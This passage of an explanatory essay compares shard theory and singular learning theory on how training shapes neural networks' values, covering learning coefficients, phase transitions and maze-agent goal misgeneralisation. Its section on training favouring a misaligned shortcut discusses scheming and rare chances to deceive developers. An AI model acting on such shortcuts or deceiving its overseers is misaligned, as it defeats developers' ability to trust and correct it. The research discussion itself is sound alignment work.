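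The solution with five arrows does not represent one input, and has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7. The solution with six arrows has a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. Its LLC is 1.5 higher because the sixth arrow fixes three numbers that were free before, and each adds 1/2. Chen and colleagues used the free energy formula to predict that the posterior would switch from five arrows to six at around 600 examples. They then sampled the posterior directly, using ten datasets at each size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula can work at modest sample sizes. The test doesn't extend below about 400 examples, where their sorting of the samples became unreliable.

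They also trained the network with SGD. The loss stayed flat for long periods at values that matched the known solutions, then dropped quickly to the next one. At each drop the estimated LLC rose, so that a graph of the loss and a graph of the LLC looked like opposing staircases. (For some of the most degenerate solutions, the estimator gave impossible negative values, though it still ranked the solutions correctly.)

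But no SGD run went from five arrows to six, although the posterior makes that transition. The two solutions may be too far apart in weight space, or a barrier of high loss may separate them. So a Bayesian transition doesn't have to occur in training. Chen and colleagues proposed the converse, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever a network moves from one kind of solution to another during training, the posterior makes the same move at some number of examples. This would mainly fail if a training transition lowered both the loss and the LLC, since the posterior would then favour the new solution from the start. In their network, the hypothesis seemed to hold for all the transitions they saw except two, where the analysis was inconclusive.

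### Transformers that generalise first and memorise later

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, with 2.65 million weights each. Each network receives a series of paired inputs and outputs and has to predict the next output. A hidden rule, a list of eight numbers, links each input to its output with some noise. Each series uses one rule from a fixed set of M rules.

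There are two good strategies. One is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the rule from the pairs seen so far and works for rules that never appeared in training. The other is to memorise the M rules and work out which of them fit the pairs. Memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training data for any finite M, but it does badly on new rules. As M grows, the difference in training loss shrinks, while the memorising solution should become more complex. The switching rule therefore predicts three patterns:

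- With few rules, memorising is both more accurate and simpler, so training should go straight to it.
- With a moderate number, ridge regression is simpler but less accurate, so training should approach it first and memorise later.
- With many rules, the switch should come so late that training ends before it.

The results matched this well. Networks trained on up to 128 rules ended up memorising, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. The two set sizes in between gave intermediate results. With 16 to 128 rules, performance on new rules first improved towards that of ridge regression, then got worse as the network specialised.

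Earlier researchers had already seen networks generalise and then memorise. The changing balance between loss and complexity explains both why the simpler generalising solution comes first and why the more accurate memorising solution replaces it. The earlier suggestion that networks favour simple solutions explains only the first, and higher accuracy explains only the second. The LLC estimates also support the explanation based on loss and complexity, since the memorising solution's LLC rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary generalising phase began.

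This evidence has gaps. Carroll and colleagues could estimate LLCs only for fully trained networks, so their estimates for memorising come from networks with small M and their estimate for ridge regression comes from networks with large M. The estimated LLC of memorising also stopped rising beyond 32 rules. They hadn't expected this, and it may mean that the networks memorised only part of the set.

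A bigger difficulty is that the networks trained above the threshold never shifted from ridge regression to memorising. The posterior should always make this shift eventually, since memorising has a lower loss for every finite M. The networks may have lacked the capacity or the training time, or they may have lost some of their ability to change. The mismatch could also reflect a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning. Carroll and colleagues investigated this but reached no firm conclusion.

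The rule also doesn't explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later switches to a general method that is simpler and has about the same loss. If the losses are equal, the rule should favour the simpler solution from the start. The smaller terms in the free energy could account for the delay, but nobody has measured them, so this explanation is hard to test.

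Murfet reported on AXRP that language models with around three million weights go through four or five stages in training, which show up only faintly in the loss. He was not certain whether phase transitions matter in very large models. According to Levine, estimators from the same theory have since found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion weights. This shows that the tools work at this scale, but not whether SGD selected those structures the way the posterior would have.

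### How training could favour a misaligned solution

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use internal model selection to argue that good training data may not be enough for alignment. Most worries about misaligned training involve data that fail to rule out a bad solution, as with the robot and its bins. This argument grants that the data do rule it out. It has five premises:

1. The training data single out the aligned behaviour, so that the aligned solution has the lowest possible average loss and no other behaviour matches it.
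2. Human values involve many special rules, edge cases and fine distinctions, so the aligned solution is complex and has a high LLC.
3. There is a shortcut that does what the developers want on most training inputs but not all. Its loss is slightly higher and its LLC is much lower.
4. The posterior favours the simpler solution until n / log n reaches Δλ / Δloss.
5. SGD moves through solutions in roughly the order that the posterior does as n grows.

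Training may therefore settle on the shortcut for a while, and if it stops early enough, the model may still be using the shortcut. The developers would then have specified the right behaviour but got a simplified version of it.

A shortcut can stay favoured for longer when the examples that expose it are rare. Suppose it goes wrong on one training example in 1,000, and each of those adds 10 to its loss. Its average loss is then 0.01 higher than the aligned solution's. If the shortcut has an LLC of 20 and the aligned solution an LLC of 120, the aligned solution becomes favoured near 117,000 examples, of which about 117 expose the shortcut. If the shortcut goes wrong on only one example in 100,000, the change happens at about 16.6 million examples. Some rare situations, such as an unusual chance to deceive a developer, may be among the most important.

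The premise that the data single out aligned behaviour is a favourable assumption for developers, so dropping it would only strengthen the argument. The premise about the posterior relies on Watanabe's theorem and the added assumption about smaller terms. The claim about SGD is a conjecture. Results from the polygon network and the transformers support it, but both also include cases where SGD and the posterior differ.

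The least tested premise is that shortcuts have lower LLCs than aligned behaviour. This is plausible, because a rule with fewer exceptions should need less of the network, but nobody has measured the LLC of an "aligned solution" in a large model or knows how to identify one. Simplicity also isn't bad in itself. In the transformer experiments, the simple solution was the one that worked on new rules, and longer training destroyed it. If a broad principle of helpfulness turned out to be simpler than a long list of exceptions, the same mathematics would favour the principle.

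Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also point out that engineers often compress a finished model, by deleting weights or storing them less precisely, so that it can run on a phone or a robot. Compression gives up some accuracy for lower complexity, so it could push a model back towards the shortcut even after training had moved past it. A developer who tested only the full model would miss this.

### Does a low LLC mean good generalisation?

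The best-known criticism of the theory concerns the meaning of "simple". *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) starts from a puzzle about generalisation. A polynomial with 500,000 adjustable terms fitted to 50,000 points will probably predict new points badly, but a neural network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits predicts new images well. Some people had taken singular learning theory to explain the difference, on the grounds that the posterior favours a low LLC, a low LLC means a simple function, and simple functions generalise.

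Skalse rejects the middle step. Which functions a Bayesian learner favours depends on its prior and on its parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Watanabe's theorem holds for almost any prior and any suitable map, including maps under which complicated functions have low LLCs. So the theorem alone can't explain why neural networks do better than polynomials. Skalse also sees little use in results about unlimited data, since classical theory already explains why learners generalise when they have enough data.

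His example is a model with 15 weights that learns polynomials. The constant term is one weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. He argues that a complicated polynomial has a lower LLC than a simple one. Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which was lower. A direct count gives a tie. To match any polynomial, the model has to get five coefficients right, and each adds 1/2 to the LLC, so the LLC is 5/2 for all of them.

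The general point still holds, because other examples support it. One is a model with a single weight u that computes (1 − u³) · x⁴. At u = 0 it gives x⁴, and the error near that point grows so slowly that the LLC is 1/6. At u = 1 it gives zero for every input and the LLC is 1/2, so by this measure x⁴ is simpler than the zero function.

Murfet accepted that such models exist. He replied that the LLC measures how hard a function is to represent with the weights of a particular model. It was never meant to measure the complexity of the function itself, as the length of the shortest computer program for it would. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all, but he agreed that it doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. He also granted that some introductions to the theory had given readers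 the wrong impression, and said that its main value for now was in understanding phase transitions, where Skalse had already allowed that it might help.

They disagree less than the title of Skalse's post suggests. Both expect low LLCs and simple functions to usually go together in real neural networks. Skalse thinks once you assume this, you no longer need the theory, because you can study the parameter-function map directly. He believes that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that SGD picks roughly at random among the settings that fit the data. His account has the advantage of being about neural networks specifically, unlike the general theorem. But a trained network's LLC is itself a property of the parameter-function map near that network's weights, and researchers can estimate it without first deciding what counts as a simple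 function.

He thinks experiments show that SGD and Bayesian inference are quite similar, so he doesn't share the common objection that real networks learn by SGD and not by Bayesian inference. He is more worried about the theory's requirement that the loss be analytic. Networks whose units output zero for negative inputs don't meet it, and he argues that highly singular points may then receive much less of the posterior than the theory predicts.

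Skalse's criticism doesn't affect most of the alignment argument, because the switching rule needs only the LLCs and the losses, whatever the LLC means. It does undermine the step from "this looks like a shortcut to us" to "this has a low LLC", because a rule with many exceptions might be easier for a network to represent than one a person can state in a sentence. Levine poses a small version of this question as an open problem about networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face using a few waves. Levine asks whether, near one of these solutions, every perfect solution with the lowest LLC must also be built from waves. The first interesting case has a clock with five hours and a network with nine hidden units.

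## Where the two agree, and what each can call a value

Shard theory and singular learning theory start from different accounts of learning, but their literatures share four claims. Nobody in either programme seems to have published a list of these shared claims.

1. A network's dispositions come largely from its training data or experience.
2. The objective used in training need not become the system's goal.
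3. Good behaviour in training doesn't reveal what the system learned.
4. To know what it learned, someone has to study its internal structure.

The firmest shared claim is that training data shapes what a model learns. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping this data, so they shape a model's internal structure only indirectly. On AXRP, Pope described a network that researchers had trained to tell whether points on a plane lay inside a circle. Most small changes to the trained network's weights altered the circle's radius, and few made an exception for a single point. The data had therefore also shaped how the network would generalise from the next example. The theories still differ on what "data" means, which is a history of actions and rewards in shard theory and a set of examples whose order doesn't matter in the Bayesian account used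 by singular learning theory.

On the training objective, the two theories agree only that it need not become the system's goal. Pope says that GPT-4's goal is not to minimise the prediction loss it was trained on. His claim is about what a system pursues, which singular learning theory has no term for. That theory's claim is that, on limited data, the posterior can favour a solution with a higher loss than the best one.

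Pope also gave an example of how a model's behaviour in training can hide what it learned. Language models often represent whether one sentence logically implies another. When researchers fine-tune such a model to classify sentence pairs by implication, it sometimes relies on how many words the sentences share. It then gets a perfect score in training but fails on new kinds of pairs, even though the right concept was available. The 2026 research agenda *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* calls the general problem behavioural degeneracy. The same good conduct could come from an aligned system, one that pursues high scores, or one that is scheming.

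The two theories agree least on the need to study internal structure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat it as a requirement for alignment. Pope's theory is about internal computations, but his hopes for alignment depend less on reading them. He thinks the key question is whether behaviour carries over from training consistently enough for developers to "empirically stumble [their] way through this problem".

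### What counts as a value

Shard theory has dealt with values from the start, but it has no agreed test for where one shard ends and another begins. *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* quotes Pope and Turner's definition, which says that a shard consists of the contextually activated computations "downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". Counting the shards in a network therefore requires deciding what makes two events similar and what makes something one computation.

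*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes identifying shards by recording every weight update during reinforcement learning, then training a sparse autoencoder on the updates. This is a network that learns to rebuild each update from a few recurring components, and each component would count as a shard. The proposal is untested. Storing the updates would take a lot of memory, the autoencoder might be too large to train, and the updates might not break down into a few components. Researchers have found that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of a language model's weights, which gives some hope on the last point.

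Even if it worked, the method could group the wrong things together. The policy that learned to grab a juice pouch in the kitchen has one weight for the pouch and one for the room. If every rewarded grab happens in the kitchen with a pouch in view, every update raises both weights equally, and the autoencoder finds one ingredient. But in the garden, only the pouch weight affects the choice. The weights therefore form one shard when grouped by training history but two when grouped by the contexts in which they affect choices, and Pope and Turner's definition requires both kinds of grouping at once.

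Shard theory also needs a way to separate values from skills and habits, which reward strengthens too. When Filan asked whether they differed structurally, Pope answered "Sort of", and mostly appealed to whether a person would endorse a change to them. Someone who programs better in Python than in JavaScript wouldn't mind a pill that reversed this by improving their JavaScript, but they would mind one that made them a worse person. This test is sensible for identifying one's own values, but it's hard to apply to a network that may have no opinion about its future self.

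Singular learning theory has the opposite problem. Its measurements are precise, but nothing in its formulas marks a structure as a value. In the dialogue *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, kave and Garrett discuss how the free energy formula applies however one divides up the weight space. If somebody had a test for whether a network values juice, they could put all the networks that pass it into one region and estimate that region's free energy. They could then use the theory to work out how strongly the data favour valuing juice, but the test itself would have to come from outside the theory.

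It could come from behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on another object. The experimenters put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24 and 100 episodes for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They then looked for one score per object such that

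P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three objects, the agent should pick the first over the second 73% of the time, the second over the third 73% of the time, and the first over the third 88% of the time. No such scores would fit an agent that preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Across 108 agents, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object was picked more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This consistency is surprising because training never required the agents to choose between objects in this way. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* draws on this experiment to treat values as variables at a level between behaviour and the network's internals, and justifies them by their ability to predict what the system does.

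### Three test cases

Applying the definitions to the same simple systems shows where they differ. The conclusions below follow from the definitions, but neither programme has endorsed them.

A robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, with a carton of juice on one of the other 24. Its controller is a lookup table with 600 entries, one for each arrangement of robot and juice. Each entry gives a move that brings the robot closer to the juice, so to an observer the robot seems to want juice.

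Pope describes shards as "lookup-table-esque", so a robot that runs on a lookup table can still have shards. If rewarded moves filled in the table, the robot has either one juice-shard or 600 tiny ones, depending on which rewards count as similar. If a programmer typed in the same 600 entries, the robot has no shards, because there were no reinforcement events. Yet the two robots would behave identically in every situation and respond identically to any later training. So the historical part of the definition may help explain where a value came from, but it doesn't help predict what the robot will do.

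Suppose each of a table's 600 entries has its own adjustable probability of making the right move, and the data come from a demonstrator who makes it 90% of the time. In singular learning theory, this is a regular model with 600 weights, so its LLC is 300. A controller with the rule "step towards the juice" built in, and one weight for how often to follow it, has the same policy and an LLC of 1/2. The lower LLC reflects a real feature of goals, which is that they summarise a lot of behaviour briefly. But a table of 600 arbitrary moves, learned from an equally arbitrary demonstrator, also has an LLC of 300, and a controller with the rule "step left" can have an LLC of 1/2. The LLC therefore reflects how compactly the model represents the behaviour, whether or not the behaviour has a purpose.

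Two networks can have the same policy but different weights. Sometimes the difference is trivial, as when one network's units are rescaled versions of the other's. In other cases it affects what the network learns next. For example, an agent might have a single weight w and a score for grabbing of w²(1 − w). The score is 0 at both w = 0 and w = 1, so the agent grabs half the time at either setting. If the data also show grabbing half the time, the loss grows like w⁴ near w = 0 and like (1 − w)² near w = 1. The LLCs are 1/4 and 1/2, and with 10,000 examples this difference favours w = 0 by a factor of about 10.

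Each agent now receives a reward for one grab, with a step size of 1. At w = 0 the score has no slope, so the reward changes nothing. At w = 1 the update moves w to 0.5 and raises the probability of grabbing to 53%. The agents had the same policy before the reward, but only the one at w = 1 could begin to learn a liking for grabbing from it.

Shard theory allows two such networks to have different values because it defines shards as computations, but it doesn't specify which changes to a computation leave the shards intact. Pope argues against utility functions on related grounds. Researchers can rewrite a neural network as an optimiser that minimises an explicit objective and gives exactly the same outputs, yet the objective is no easier to interpret than the original weights. This is also a problem for shards, because if a rewrite can turn a network into an optimiser without changing its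 behaviour, another could presumably merge two shards or split one.

*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) warns that a parameter in a singular model has no unique role, so checking the parameters can't show whether the model has learned what its designer intended. "Internal structure" therefore has to mean something more abstract than a list of parameters.

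Garrett gives another example of why the internal form of a value might matter. A person and an AI behave alike, but the person explicitly maximises a utility function while the AI follows a collection of contextual heuristics. Both then learn that souls, which the person cared about, don't exist. The person starts looking for a way into another world that has them, while the AI decides that this search diverts resources from its implicit goal of making the people in front of it smile. Their behaviour had matched only in the situations that had come up so far, which is the only kind of match a developer can check. They never had the same policy, because a policy covers every possible observation, including the news about souls.

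A robot that delivers parcels when its battery is full and goes to the charger when it is low may have two values or only one. Shard theory could describe it as having a parcel-shard and a charging-shard that control its behavior in different contexts. But a robot that valued only parcels would also recharge, because it can't deliver with a flat battery. The owner could test which explanation is right by announcing that the robot will be scrapped after one last delivery. If it has enough charge for the trip, a robot that values only parcels has no reason to visit the charger.

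Shard theorists offer two accounts of how such pulls interact. In Pope and Turner's bidding account, both pulls affect the same choice. If the delivery pull adds 2 to the score for delivering and the charging pull subtracts 1.5, the robot delivers 62% of the time, and deleting the charging pull would raise this to 88%. Elsewhere Pope describes people and models as having "conditional transition functions between goals", so that they pursue one goal until something switches them to another. In that case, deleting a goal that isn't currently selected should change nothing until the next switch. He adds that we shouldn't tie goals to a whole model or to one region of a brain. If he is right, the pulls would be harder to find. An experimenter who could delete a pull could test which account is right, and Pope's example of an agent pulled towards both cheese and a corner of a maze is simple enough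 to try.

The ordinary LLC can't separate the pulls. If they use separate weights, have LLCs of 3 and 5, and contribute separately to the loss, the network's LLC is 8, but a network with a single, more complex value could have the same total. It would also be hard to separate the pulls using Brown and Young's scores, since each choice frequency is an average over 100 mazes. An agent that always preferred crosses when it was near its starting point and rings when it was further away might appear to have a mild preference for one of them. Their 89.73% is good evidence that the agents had stable average preferences, but weak evidence about whether those preferences depended on where the agent was.

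### Bridges between the theories

One of shard theory's developers suggested a more continuous picture in an early forum comment. A three-layer network might be rewarded for manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. If each layer handled one task and credit assignment were perfect, a reward for maths would never change the layer that helps people, and one could describe the layers as three agents with different values. Real specialisation is much less tidy, so the developer proposed a continuous distribution over possible internal agents and called its dense regions shards. On this view, no version of a value is the "true" one, just as no single sample from a bell curve is, and an AI's values could overlap with ours without matching exactly.

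These dense regions are different from the high-probability regions of a Bayesian posterior. The posterior is a distribution over settings of the whole network, and a trained network is one point in that space. The comment's distribution is over the parts of one network, so a single point in the posterior's space would contain many shards. The comment also gives no way to measure density. Doing so would require deciding how similar two computations are, a problem the definition of a shard already had.

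The LLC can be estimated for part of a network. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied small language models made mainly of attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. Their method freezes all the weights outside one head and estimates an LLC for that head alone. The estimate can also use data other than the training set, such as computer code, to measure how much the head's exact weights matter on that kind of text. Wang and colleagues call both versions refined LLCs.

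The heads' LLCs followed similar curves early in training and then separated. An automatic clustering of the curves matched the researchers' independent classification of the heads by function. In the second layer, heads that followed simple rules had lower LLCs. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. Heads with higher LLCs had memorised a larger number of common phrases. Two induction heads had almost identical LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they disabled each head in turn, the one with the higher LLC on code did matter more for text with punctuation and special characters.

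This is the closest that singular learning theory comes to measuring a shard, because it covers both a component and the contexts in which the component matters. Applied to an agent, it might show that some part of the network needs precise weights only when juice is around. But it wouldn't show whether that part makes the agent seek juice, avoid it or merely recognise it. Likewise, an induction head's LLC doesn't show that the head is a skill rather than a value. The researchers also knew where to look, because the architecture divides the network into heads, whereas a value could be spread over many heads or share one with several other values. The LLC estimates are also rough, so Wang and colleagues trust their order more than their size.

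Garrett Baker, who wrote *My hopes for alignment*, has made the most direct attempt to combine the programmes. From January 2024, he worked under Murfet and Hoogland in a research training programme and used shard theory's vocabulary to describe what he studied. He argued in *What and Why* (2024) that the field had many experiments and many theories, but few experiments that tested a theory. In *Garrett Baker salary to study the development of values of RL agents*, he planned to watch values develop during reinforcement learning and extend singular learning theory to cover what he saw.

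He began with a maze-solving agent but learned little from it, because the reward rose suddenly, the changes in strategy during that rise were subtle, and the network was larger than the task needed. He then moved to Craftax, a survival game that rewards each achievement only once. After an agent was first rewarded for placing a plant, it planted all the time, although further plants earned nothing. Over later episodes it slowly went back to placing one. In shard theory's terms, Baker reports a consistent pattern in which the contexts that activate a shard expand suddenly after the first reward, then shrink as the agent learns what actually leads to that reward.

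These results are preliminary and come from a funding proposal, but they fit the earlier kitchen example well. Ordinary reinforcement-learning theory predicts much the same pattern, so the result supports shard theory's account of learning but doesn't show that shards are a useful unit. Baker also takes seriously the worry that such agents may not have values yet. He replies that there is evidence of a chess network looking ahead at future moves, and that we should still learn something from simpler agents about the ones that search.

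Brown and Young connect the two theories without examining the network's internals. Their method, latent policy gradients, starts with a few numbers that determine an imaginary agent's preferences. It adjusts those numbers by gradient ascent towards whatever would earn reward in training, with a term that keeps the choices somewhat random, and uses the result to predict what the real agent will choose. This is close to shard theory's account of reward, applied to a few preferences instead of millions of weights. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* describes formalising and testing shard theory in this way as a later goal, after showing that the approach works on language models. The method doesn't require a preference to correspond to a separate circuit, so it could succeed even if networks contain no shards.

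### Could a shard form in a phase transition?

If singular learning theory could detect when a shard forms, the lack of a definition would matter less. Baker's plants are the nearest thing to a reported case, and he says that the main stage changes in Craftax seem to happen when the agent finds a new source of reward. But a sudden change in behaviour isn't necessarily a Bayesian phase transition. In the switching rule, the data keep coming from the same source, and the favoured solution changes because the amount of data grows. In Craftax, the agent's discovery changes the data, because it has no examples of planting earning reward until it places its first plant. Even a simple learner with no competing solutions would change its behaviour after that.

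Shard theory does not require a sudden change either. A juice-shard could grow entirely in small, shrinking steps, as the two-action policy did, with no plateau or rapid switch. A transition is more likely later, when the agent moves from reflexes to planning and a new computation that represents outcomes might replace many separate habits. This computation would probably need more precise weights in some components, but the agent would do better in situations that the habits handled badly. The free energy formula describes this kind of trade-off between complexity and fit.

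To check this, a researcher could track refined LLCs for parts of an agent while it learns to plan, using situations with and without juice. If one part's LLC rose sharply only in situations with juice, that would show when and where something formed. The researcher would still have to move the juice, offer alternatives and disable that part to find out whether it drives the agent toward juice or only helps the agent recognise a carton. These tests are needed because a distinct stage of training can produce a mechanism that isn't a value. In the small transformers that Wang and colleagues studied, for example, such a stage produces induction heads, which copy text.

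## One maze task studied from both sides

Researchers from both programmes have studied agents that head for a corner because the reward used to be there. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze where the cheese always lay in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the mouse still got through the maze skilfully, but it ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The video-game agent that ran past its coin comes from the same paper.

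Their formal definition compares two explanations of the mouse's path: that the mouse is pursuing some reward, or that it is running some policy with no particular aim. If the path is more probable under the first explanation, but the mouse earns little of the reward its designers intended, its goal has misgeneralised.

Langosco and colleagues also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a square region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. With a wider region, the mouse got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze. Somewhat to their surprise, it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though a mouse that went to the corner square and stopped would often miss the cheese during training. They suggested that agents learn such substitutes when the substitutes are simpler than the intended goal or lead to reward more often.

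### Two pulls in one finished network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of these networks. Turner supervised the study and collected other people's forecasts of its results beforehand. The network has 3.5 million weights, and Langosco's group had trained it for 200 million steps with the cheese always in the top right 5×5 region.

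Mini and colleagues first looked only at behaviour. The mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a single "decision square". They ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of those mazes.

Always guessing "cheese" is therefore right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when it was

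- far from the top right corner in a straight line,
- many steps from the decision square, or
- far from the decision square in a straight line.

The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is odd, because the mouse can't walk through walls. If the mouse cared only about reaching the cheese quickly, the number of steps would matter instead. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pull towards it, which is how values work in shard theory.

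Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese has the weakest of the three effects. Without it, the model is still right 81.7% of the time, because straight-line distance and steps usually rise together. Mini and colleagues say they are more cautious about this effect than about that of steps. They also fitted the same model to 13 networks, each trained with a different size of cheese region. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when the cheese was more steps away, and also when it was farther from the corner. Straight-line distance from the decision square had the expected effect in nine networks, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The evidence for the corner's effect is much stronger, since leaving out the cheese's distance from the corner lowers the model's accuracy to 75.9%.

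The size of the training region also mattered, in a way shard theory can easily explain. The networks trained with the cheese in a 1×1 or 2×2 region never went after cheese outside the top right 5×5 region, while those trained on larger regions sometimes did. If the cheese never moves, a pull towards cheese and a pull towards the corner lead to the same reward. Once the cheese moves around enough, the mouse needs to look for it.

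Next, they looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers called activations. In eleven of these channels, the high activations moved with the cheese. To test what these eleven channels do, the researchers replaced their activations with those from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

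The gap between 11% and 40% is good evidence that the channels carry the cheese's location. The evidence is weaker on a broader measure, the average change in the probability of every move at every square. That change was 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when it was elsewhere, compared with 0.60% and 0.54% for eleven other channels picked at random. So the cheese's location matters for the chosen channels and not for the random ones, but the chosen channels must also carry something else.

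In the most striking experiment, the researchers changed a single activation out of 32,768. They set it to +5.5 in channel 55, at the position corresponding to a chosen square of the maze, and the mouse often went to that square. They scored this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct move at each step of the direct path. In 13×13 mazes the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. If the probabilities were the same at every step, that difference would double the chance of walking a ten-step path without a mistake, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

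The mouse was harder to redirect to squares far from its usual route to the top right. Real cheese on a square attracted it more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

They could also weaken the pull towards cheese. They recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and took the difference. Subtracting this "cheese vector" at every later step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects.

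Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context. It pursues the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, features of the maze predict which, and different edits affect the two goals. Pursuing only the corner would not have earned full reward in training, because it doesn't always collect the cheese. The network may also have more than two goals, because in some mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner.

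I think the evidence for separate pulls is fairly good, but the evidence that the eleven channels are part of a value is weaker.

The channels might only record where the cheese is. If you tell a hungry person that the bread is in another cupboard, they will go there because you have changed their belief, not their appetite. The cheese vector has the same problem. It worked in other mazes only when their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, and its effect was often identical to hiding the cheese. Mini and colleagues suggest that subtracting it probably stops the network from seeing cheese at that spot. The top-right vector is a better candidate for a value, because they suspect it raises the priority of going to the corner.

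Later studies of these networks partly support the picture of two pulls. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) removed the cheese, and in their example the mouse moved up with a probability above 80%. They wondered whether the corner was a stop on the way to the cheese, but when they put the mouse in the top right corner and the cheese at the bottom left, the mouse moved left, towards the cheese, less than 10% of the time. Each result comes from a single maze, so they illustrate the corner pull but don't measure it.

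*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer of the network that Mini and colleagues studied represent a direction, such as "go up". When the cheese is in the training region, these channels point along the route to it. When the cheese is elsewhere, they often point along the route to the top right. Two goals may be competing for control of the same channels, or the network may have one route-finding mechanism that gives wrong answers in mazes unlike those it was trained on.

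Separate goals may also share parts of the network. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the cheese-channel work to an agent that has to collect several items. The network marks places of interest with strongly negative activations, which fade towards zero as the agent collects each item. A shared map of places would fit shard theory's account of behaviour, but not its proposal that shards are loosely coupled subnetworks.

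### A posterior over policies

Singular learning theory was of little use for studying reinforcement learning until Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, including Murfet, extended it in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They published the paper in January 2026 and revised it in November.

Their first step is to replace the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable expected reward and what a policy obtains. If the best policy earns 0.9 on average and another earns 0.6, the other policy's regret is 0.3. The posterior then has the same form as before:

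posterior at w ∝ prior at w × exp(−n · G_n(w))

Here n is the number of episodes and G_n(w) is the regret of the policy with weights w, estimated from those episodes. Statisticians call this distribution a generalised posterior rather than an ordinary Bayesian one, because regret isn't the negative logarithm of a probability.

Estimating the regret is harder than estimating a loss because different policies produce different episodes. Elliott and colleagues correct for this with importance weights:

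G_n(w) = average of (probability of the episode under w / probability under the policy that produced it) × (regret of the episode)

Suppose a mouse comes to a fork with cheese on the right, so going right has a regret of 0 and going left has a regret of 1. The policy that collected the data went each way half the time. We want to evaluate a policy that goes left only 10% of the time. Each episode that went left gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and half the episodes went left, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1, which is the correct regret. On average the estimate is correct whichever policy collected the data, as long as it sometimes takes every path.

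The two programmes are connected because following the slope of G_n downhill gives a version of the policy-gradient update that shard theorists start from. Shard theorists study what each update strengthens, while Elliott and colleagues study which regions of weights the whole objective favours.

Their main theorem says that the free energy formula still holds, with regret in place of loss:

F ≈ n · G_n + λ · log n

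The switching rule carries over too, so with little data the posterior can favour a simpler policy that has higher regret.

The theorem assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds when the environment is deterministic (each action always has the same result) and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails when rewards depend on chance. If a slot machine pays 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, the best expected reward is 1, so a pull that pays 2 has a regret of −1.

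Luck is a problem because it adds noise to G_n. Without luck, an optimal policy has zero regret in every episode it can produce, so its G_n is exactly zero. With luck, G_n fluctuates even for an optimal policy. When G_n is multiplied by n, these fluctuations grow roughly like the square root of n, so they could become much larger than a complexity term that grows only like log n. The restriction to environments without luck is less severe than it sounds for language models, because a model that writes an answer for a fixed automatic grader is in a deterministic environment, though one that talks to a person is not.

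For policies that are only locally optimal, the theorem needs a further condition on how much the estimates vary, which researchers must check case by case. This matters because the argument about alignment concerns these inferior policies. The theorem also requires the policy to be an analytic function of the weights, and the network in Elliott and colleagues' experiment fails this requirement for the reason Skalse gave about the original theory. The link to SGD is still missing too, so they treat the formula as a source of predictions to test.

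### Three stages on an open grid

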